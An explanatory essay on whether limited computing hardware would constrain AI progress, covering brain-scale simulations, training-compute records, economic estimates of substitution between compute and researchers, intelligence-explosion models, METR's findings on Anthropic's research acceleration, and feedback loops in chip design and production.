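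Microsoft's two sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Launches 'World’s First AI Superfactory'*, so a signal needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them. This delay is negligible if a training run exchanges updates once every 33 seconds. But if a developer split the matrices of one 80-layer model between the sites, producing a single token would take 160 exchanges. These would add about 0.9 seconds of delay, making the model's writing slower than human thought. Splitting the layers instead would require only one trip each way per token, or 11 milliseconds. That would still cap the model at about 90 tokens a second, so a developer that wanted a single copy to think much faster would have to keep all of that copy's chips close together.

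## What brain-scale simulations and record training runs show

A supercomputer avoids the delay of sending data between cities because all its processors are in one building. Since 2009, several teams have used such machines to simulate networks as large as an animal's brain, while AI developers have set records by training larger models. These results show that hardware of a given size works and indicate roughly what it costs to use.

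A record simulation or training run does not by itself show how much hardware a given level of intelligence requires. A computer that has simulated as many neurons as a cat has may still be too small for a cat's intelligence, and a new model trained on 100,000 chips could perhaps have been trained on fewer.

### Networks the size of a brain

In November 2009 IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most important for memory and attention. The network had a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, according to The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009). Each simulated neuron fired when it had received enough signals from others, and the synapses could grow stronger or weaker with use.

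The simulation ran on Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports that Dawn had 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of working memory, and that the network filled nearly all of that memory, or about 14 bytes per synapse. At the same rate, the 5 × 10^14 synapses in Bostrom's estimate for a human brain would take about 7,000 terabytes, roughly fifty times Dawn's memory. The simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than a brain, depending on how often the neurons fired, although R&D World's *Moving Closer to a Cognitive Computing Chip* called it "near-real-time".

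Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the essay with Loosemore, gave his opinion of the project in a 2011 interview, Dambrot's *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*. He called it "a wonderful hardware demonstration". The network was about as large as a cat's brain and had similarly many connections, but IBM had connected the neurons at random. It therefore lacked the structure and the dynamics of a cat's brain, which nobody knew in enough detail to copy. (IBM in fact ran two versions. In one of them, the odds of a connection between two types of cell followed measurements from real brains, but chance still decided which individual cells were connected.)

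An untrained language model likewise has as many weights as the trained one and needs as much memory and arithmetic to produce each token, but it writes gibberish. The memory and computation needed to run a network depend on its size and hardly at all on whether its connections do anything useful.

Goertzel made a related criticism of the Blue Brain Project, which simulated a small column of cortex in far more detail. The simulated column behaved like a real one statistically, but it did not respond to particular inputs as real tissue would. He compared this to a copy of his speech that matched its acoustic statistics but lost the information in it.

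IBM's simulation was a useful test of Dawn, the computer it ran on. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* quotes Michel McCoy, a manager at Livermore, who was pleased that the runs had helped "shake out" Dawn's hardware and software by using every part of the machine and all of its memory. The Gordon Bell Prize is awarded for high-performance computing, not neuroscience.

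Later simulations were larger or more detailed.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times |
| IBM, 2012 | Sequoia, about 1.6 million cores | 530 billion | over 100 trillion | about 1,500 times |
| Japanese and German team, 2013 | K computer, 82,944 processors | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times |
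| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, about 150,000 processors | about 9 million | 26 billion | about 30 times |

IBM's 2012 network had about as many synapses as Moravec had allowed for a human brain, and several times as many neurons, but it showed no intelligence because it lacked the right connections. Size is therefore not sufficient for intelligence. The network took 25 minutes to simulate each second of activity, but its slowness does not explain the result, because a mind running at that speed would still be thinking.

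In 2013, a team using Japan's K computer needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of randomly connected neurons. The team said its purpose was to test the limits of its software and the machine, not to learn about the brain.

Such slow simulations also don't show that intelligence needs an enormous computer. The K computer could do about 10^16 operations a second, ten times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain, yet it ran a network about a sixtieth of the size of a human brain 2,400 times slower than real time. But Carlsmith was assuming the right software, whereas the simulation had to follow every signal through every synapse.

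In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute, the University of Electro-Communications and other institutions simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They used measurements of cell types and their connections, and divided each neuron into many compartments to follow electrical signals along its branches. Fugaku is about 40 times as fast as the K computer, but the mouse network had less than a hundredth as many neurons as the one simulated on K. Allowing for how much slower than real time each simulation ran, the mouse simulation had roughly a hundred times as much computing power available per neuron for every simulated second.

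This answers part of Goertzel's objection, since the mouse network was not just a random network of the right size. But it had no body and none of a mouse's experience, and realistic electrical activity does not prove that a simulation can do what a mouse can do. The best test would be whether the simulated animal could behave like a real one, for example by learning its way through a maze.

### The cat detector on 16,000 cores and on three machines

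In 2012 Quoc Le, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a network on 10 million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos, each 200 pixels square. The network compressed each image and then rebuilt it from the compressed version. Training adjusted about a billion weights to make the rebuilt images more accurate.

The researchers then looked for single artificial neurons that responded to particular things. One reacted strongly to human faces and another to cat faces, though nobody had taught the network what a cat was. The cat neuron could separate pictures with cats from pictures without them about 75% of the time. It was far from a reliable detector, since always answering "no cat" would have been right about 65% of the time.

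Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. The network was too large for one machine, so Google spread each copy over 169 machines and trained several copies at once on different images.

A year later, Adam Coates, Ng and others trained a network similar in size and design to Google's in a couple of days on three machines. Each machine had four gaming graphics cards, and a fast network connected the machines. With 16 such machines, the team could train a network with 11 billion weights, about eleven times as many as Google's.

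The number of machines had fallen by a factor of more than 300, but their combined theoretical speed had fallen much less. The twelve graphics cards could do about 37 trillion operations a second in total. A processor core of the time could do perhaps 10 to 20 billion, so Google's 16,000 cores were about four to nine times as fast as the cards in theory. Most of the saving came from doing the arithmetic on a few chips, which were cheaper and needed to wait much less for data from other machines.

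A successful run sets only an upper limit on the hardware a task requires. Google used 1,000 machines in the 2012 experiment because its software was written for the ordinary servers it already owned in large numbers. Within a year, the same task could be done with less hardware.

The brain simulations show only how much hardware is enough to simulate that many neurons. None of them produced intelligence, so they do not set even an upper limit on the hardware it requires.

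### Leading models below the record

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 25 times as much as GPT-4's.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those frontier models therefore surpassed Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its training compute. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to rapid improvements in algorithms.

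| Model | Training compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | outside estimate |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | 10^27 FLOP | outside estimate from the size of a cluster |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic |

The estimate for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, comes from an online discussion, *my picture of the present in ai*, and predates Kaplan's article. It assumes that an AI company could give one training run 300 megawatts of chips, equal to about 200,000 H100s, for three months at 40% of their peak speed. The estimate therefore reflects what the hardware could do, but the company may prefer to use it for something else. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's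 *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

The Mythos estimate may still be about right, because Anthropic's statement covers only most of the models. Vladimir Nesov made this point in a LessWrong forum reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and suggested that Mythos and a related model, Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models by November, the newest of them clearly ahead of anything it sold.

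Nesov nevertheless lowered his estimates. He had thought that training an earlier Claude model used about 50,000 H100s and now guesses 25,000. He also guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then have made training about three times as efficient. If so, Anthropic could now produce an equally good model with 10^26 FLOP, much as Coates repeated Google's result on a smaller machine.

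Some laws rely on the assumption that the most capable models need the largest training runs. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10^25.

### More compute, but how much more ability?

A larger training run does not guarantee a more capable model either. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict text and measure its average error, called the loss. They then use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems. A larger pretraining run normally lowers the loss, but the loss does not determine what the finished model can do.

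OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model with a pretraining loss of 0.876, better than the 0.902 of the company's reasoning model o3. Yet GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while o3 scored 149. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the Claude and OpenAI losses are not comparable because the two companies measure loss on different texts. This does not affect the comparisons within each company. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so o3's higher score does not mean it took less compute in total than GPT-4.5.

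In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR that the loss then fell four to ten times as fast in 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, without a similar acceleration in measured capabilities.

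Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on the loss. He writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that models could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99 and reason usefully in steps at about 0.91, and that powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. But he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer may be able to predict how much a bigger computer will lower the loss without knowing whether the resulting model could do a researcher's work.

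### The cost of finding the recipe

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 51,000 H100s for 90 days at a quarter of their peak speed. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for each chip, it would cost between $170 million and $330 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Even at the higher price, the run would equal about 3% of that quarter's spending.

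Much of the rest goes to research, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for it. A small final run may also depend on a larger run that isn't counted in its total. For example, Nesov suspects that one of Anthropic's mid-sized models learned partly from the larger Mythos.

The compute needed to train a model is therefore a poor guide to the compute needed to invent it. A rival that knew Anthropic's methods and had its data might match a leading model with 50,000 chips, but one that had to discover the methods might need many times more. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. Even if he is right, that developer might need an enormous number of chips for its experiments.

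## Estimates of how far AI research can speed up on fixed hardware

If experiments take up most of a developer's chips, AI systems that do research can speed up its work only to the extent that better thinking replaces experiments. Since 2025, economists and forecasters have tried to measure how far that substitution can go, using company spending, the history of software and, most recently, records from inside an AI laboratory. Some of their estimates imply an intelligence explosion and others a slowdown.

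### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution from the way AI companies responded to prices. The more a company increases its compute per researcher as chips become cheaper relative to wages, the more easily one can replace the other. For a company that keeps the cost of its research as low as possible,

$$\ln\frac{K}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

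where *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of researchers, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. The slope, *σ*, is the elasticity.

The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. On this estimate, a fixed stock of chips would not cap the pace of research.

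Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the largest training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The same purchases lead to opposite conclusions because raw compute was getting cheaper while these large experiments were getting more expensive.

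One statistical check counts against the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, accounting for the size of a company's training runs should not have changed the elasticity, but it changed the result completely.

The version based on large experiments has a worse data problem. Companies do not publish their research compute for each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on exactly this ratio, so the assumption holds that number constant for every company and year. Researchers can learn little about how companies respond to an input's price when the input never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The ratio is also doubtful for 2024 itself, since Epoch AI estimates that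 final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research budget for compute that year.

The other figures are rough too, because the staff numbers include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the elasticity for raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements. The estimate for large experiments stayed near or below zero in every check, but all the checks used the same assumed ratio.

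### Whether progress outruns difficulty

Even if researchers can do without more chips, they may run out of easy discoveries. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the problem with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second needs six papers, which take two researchers three months, and the third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. These times add up to eight months, so progress in the model becomes infinite by then. The threshold between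 slowing down and speeding up is a twofold increase in the papers needed, because the workforce also doubles each time.

Eth and Davidson measure this balance by the returns to research, written here as *R*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. If AI does the research on fixed hardware, each doubling takes

$$2^{1/R-1}$$

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *R* is above 1. The table applies the formula to their estimates for several kinds of software.

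| Kind of software | Returns, *R* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Learning by trial and error, efficiency in using data | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 times |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 times |

The image recognition figure has a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and Eth and Davidson consider it more relevant to leading AI than the others. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. But researchers made all this progress with computing power that grew every year, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware. This range includes both explosion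 and slowdown. The size of the reduction is a judgement, since there is no period without hardware growth to measure it from.

Progress could be fast for a while even if *R* were below 1. With *R* at 0.7 and a first doubling that took one month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings would make software about 30 times as efficient in ten months.

The time it takes to train a new model might also limit the pace. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. They expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent one.

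### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses the same reasoning to make a forecast. The forecast starts when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, having 30 times as many researchers makes research only 2.8 times as fast, because the researchers partly duplicate one another's work and the chips for experiments stay the same. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a further factor of 5.5, a larger gain because it causes no duplication. Together the two changes make research about 15 times as fast, but Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious central estimate of 8, with a range from 2 to 32.

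Their estimate of *R* shows how much such forecasts depend on judgement. They start from 1.4 for image recognition and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because the compute for experiments has stopped growing, and to 1.7 because researchers on fixed hardware cannot make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns worsen as software improves. Without the doubling alone, the final figure would be well below 1.

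Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges. At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years in 18%. Three years of progress means a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They ask readers not to trust the exact numbers. The largest uncertainty is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which they estimate at between 6 and 16 factors of ten.

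The forecast also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is exactly 1, so there is no ceiling on the pace of research. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of total progress in one year requires six years of software progress. With the elasticity of 0.7 that economists found in factories, and equal weights for compute and labour, research could run at most about five times as fast as today. (Davidson's figure of about six comes from rounding the exponent *r* to −0.4.) Even with unlimited researchers, progress would fall short of the three-year mark and far short of the ten-year mark.

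### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI already improves AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which they use to measure capability, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has taken about one doubling of effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort again, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

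Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below 15%.

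The 9% average is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than staff time. But the gain per point may have risen recently. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10%, the last eight would have raised it 3.6-fold, or more than 17% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

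The threshold may have risen above 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding AIs had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year but algorithmic progress is not, each doubling of effort achieves less, which raises the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI may speed up only some of the work, such as optimising code whose results are easy to check. If training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, cutting the compute for one step to almost nothing at most doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step too.

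### Enough kinds of work and enough workers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions an assumption behind most of these models, that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can do the work of a brilliant one. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work one chip can do on those tasks.

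Let *A* be the level of AI technology. On a fixed stock of chips, the amount of work that AIs can do grows in proportion to *A^η*, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks in proportion to *A^(−μ)*. Ideas also get harder to find. Each 1% rise in *A* lowers the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve by *β*%. Doubling the research effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^*λ*, where *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. Finally, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he assumes to be below 1. An explosion then requires both

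$$\lambda\eta > \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\mu > (1-\sigma)\beta$$

The left inequality, for efficiency, means that the supply of artificial labour must grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. Otherwise, AI may be able to do almost every task, but the same limited workforce has to cover all of them. The right inequality, for capability, means that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise, the chips could support millions of artificial researchers, but they would be held up by the tasks that only people can do.

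Each condition can be written as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task on which a model succeeds on half of its attempts. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth to software and the rest to more compute, and gets a ratio of 3.45.

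Both central estimates are above 1, but both are uncertain. In 200,000 simulations, the efficiency condition held 56% of the time and the capability condition 85%. Both held in 49% of the simulations, producing an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published estimates.

The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. It counts only the chips that run artificial researchers, so they never have to wait for an experiment. The 49% therefore doesn't account for the main reason people give for expecting a compute limit. The model also leaves out one possible source of speed, because it would count an AI that was better than any human at choosing what to study as only a more efficient worker.

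Whether an explosion occurs in the simulations depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs combined. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

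Published estimates of this rate vary widely. One, based on the falling price of using AI, is 3.2-fold a year. At the low end, Gundlach and colleagues found that gains independent of the size of the training run come to only about 9% a year. Tadepalli combines these with two other estimates. If the low figure is right for research on fixed hardware, the efficiency ratio is about 0.1 and a software explosion is impossible in his model.

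The question is again whether better algorithms need bigger computers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an improved algorithm helps only if the developer has enough compute to use it. With hardware fixed, capabilities would then stop rising however good the algorithms became. But they also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models. If the hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for improvements at the scale they had.

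Naam disputes the capability estimate from another direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. It cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to applying METR's trend to research work. But at Tadepalli's central estimate, the capability condition would still just hold if the time horizon grew only a third as fast.

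### How many researchers can work at once

All these growth models assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, though by less and less. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot be true without limit. In his example, no number of engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

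AI research has two limits of this kind. Some steps in an experiment must happen in order, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each one. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit for a single computation. Researchers also have to divide the work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Beyond a certain number at any given moment, extra researchers mostly repeat work others are already doing.

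Better tools can raise that number. Trammell calls them parallelization technology and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Artificial researchers should also be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. At present, copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the value of having many.

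The outcome depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of the artificial workforce, they never become the bottleneck, and the usual models still apply. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

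Trammell's argument therefore adds a requirement for an intelligence explosion. If algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, there is no explosion in his model either. If they have improved faster, the outcome still depends on how quickly the tools improve, which researchers have hardly begun to measure.

The time needed to build each new model imposes a similar limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how an improvement spreads from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose each gain in research ability leads to a gain twice as large in the next generation, and a generation takes three months. The gains can then double at most every three months, however many researchers or chips the developer adds. To go faster, the developer would have to shorten the development cycle.

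Burtsev also shows that fast progress does not prove that feedback is self-amplifying. A company can move quickly because it has more money, staff or compute, even if each gain from AI leads to a smaller one in the next generation. The feedback can also become strong enough to sustain itself before anyone notices an acceleration.

### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and reported on 5 November 2026 that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with the help of its own models. The comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

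METR relied partly on test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be read as showing one jump in otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models' scores rule out that reading.

METR concluded that more computing power did not explain the acceleration. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also considered new staff, new data and a research breakthrough, and decided that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

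Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. The test scores also measure performance on well-defined tasks, on which AI may be improving faster than on others.

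Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so this was not a test of research on fixed hardware either. METR's finding means the extra chips did not cause the acceleration, but it does not show whether the company could have kept up the new pace without them.

Other measures give larger speed-ups. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If the pace of progress only doubled while code output rose eightfold and productivity rose fourfold, writing code was probably not the main constraint.

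This gap is not good evidence that compute is the limit, because the speed-up is still too small to show that. Suppose AI has in effect quadrupled research labour, and compute and labour have equal weight in the usual formula. With an elasticity of 1, which implies no ceiling, research should go twice as fast. With an elasticity of 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about five, it should go 1.8 times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 covers both. With a hundred times the labour, the predicted speed-ups would be 10 and 3.7, which even a rough measurement could distinguish.

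Results on tests of research skill are also mixed. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in an AI research project. Its 2025 models did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but often fail at complex debugging. Good judgement about experiments would save more compute than any other ability, so the improvement from 50% to 64% may matter more than how much code models write.

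Forecasters have reacted strongly to the evidence from Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a simple model in which the gain in coding speed over normal grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's leader, estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain of 100%, so one doubling of the gain would make coding three times as fast and a second would make it five times as fast. In November, after METR's report, the group concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half in *Quickly, There's No Time*. These forecasts add little independent evidence about fixed hardware because they rest largely on METR's estimate.

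### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues propose that an AI company give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Such a trial would measure the elasticity directly, without relying on prices or guesses about past spending. It would be expensive with human researchers, so the company could vary the number of AI agents instead. A cheaper but weaker method would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, and twice both.

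The trial would have to vary the amount of labour very widely, because the rival theories' predictions barely differ for small increases. A hundredfold increase would be difficult with people but feasible with AI agents. The company would also have to keep the chips that run the agents separate from the chips for their experiments. If both came from one pool, adding agents would reduce the number of experiments, and the company could not separate the effect of more labour from the effect of fewer experiments.

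Trammell suggests a similar test of how far research can be divided. Larger and larger groups of AI agents would each have the same amount of time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The time is fixed because progress also slows as a project uses up its easy ideas, and in a longer test that slowdown could look like poor teamwork. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the limit on dividing research can rise.

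Experiments on a small model like NanoGPT cannot show whether research needs large experiments. A company could test this by letting some teams try their ideas only on small models and others on much larger ones, with the same total compute, and then trying each team's best ideas in a full-size training run. If the teams restricted to small models did nearly as well, the low elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers that Whitfill and Wu found for near-frontier experiments would be misleading.

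Companies could also learn much from records they already keep. Anthropic has divided its AI research into 378 types of tasks, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli could not use the ratings because the company published only overall shares. He most wants better figures for how fast leading models are becoming more efficient. Measuring this at several model sizes would show how much of the gain a developer could keep if its hardware stopped growing.

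## How fast AI could expand its own hardware

AI systems that take over AI research might run short of chips for their experiments, and progress might then stop accelerating. It could accelerate again if AI increased the supply of computing power by designing better chips or building more factories to make them.

### Three feedback loops

In Forethought's article on the types of intelligence explosion, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three loops in which better AI helps produce still better AI. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips for existing factories to make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories. The table gives rough estimates for each loop.

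| Loop | Work AI would have to take over | Delay in each cycle | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | about 3 months to train a model | 50% | about 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | research and design at chip companies | many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | about 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | mining, transport, building and running factories | years to build a factory | 80% | about 10^5-fold on Earth |

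Davidson and his co-authors estimate a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would keep accelerating by themselves after AI had taken over all the work, and a 90% chance for all three loops. These estimates ignore obstacles such as regulation and war. They therefore think an intelligence explosion is likely even if better software alone cannot produce one, but it would start more slowly.

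The chip technology loop would require AI to do the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits on silicon. AI companies will probably find this harder to automate than their own research, because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and many experiments need a laboratory. The delay also depends on what AI improves. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design at once, but a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first.

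In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research doubled computing power per dollar five times. Doubling it once each time would be enough to sustain an acceleration. The estimate of 65% is cautious because those inputs included equipment as well as thinking, and because improvements should get harder near the physical limits. Current types of chips could improve about a hundredfold. The millionfold figure is for chips that approach the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit.

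The energy available on Earth limits chip production, and capturing all the sun's output would raise that limit another billionfold. AI chips now draw tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If they draw 30 gigawatts, 100,000 times as many equally efficient chips would need 3,000 terawatts, roughly 150 times the power humanity now uses. Such distant limits hardly affect the first few years of an explosion, which depend on the delays in expanding hardware.

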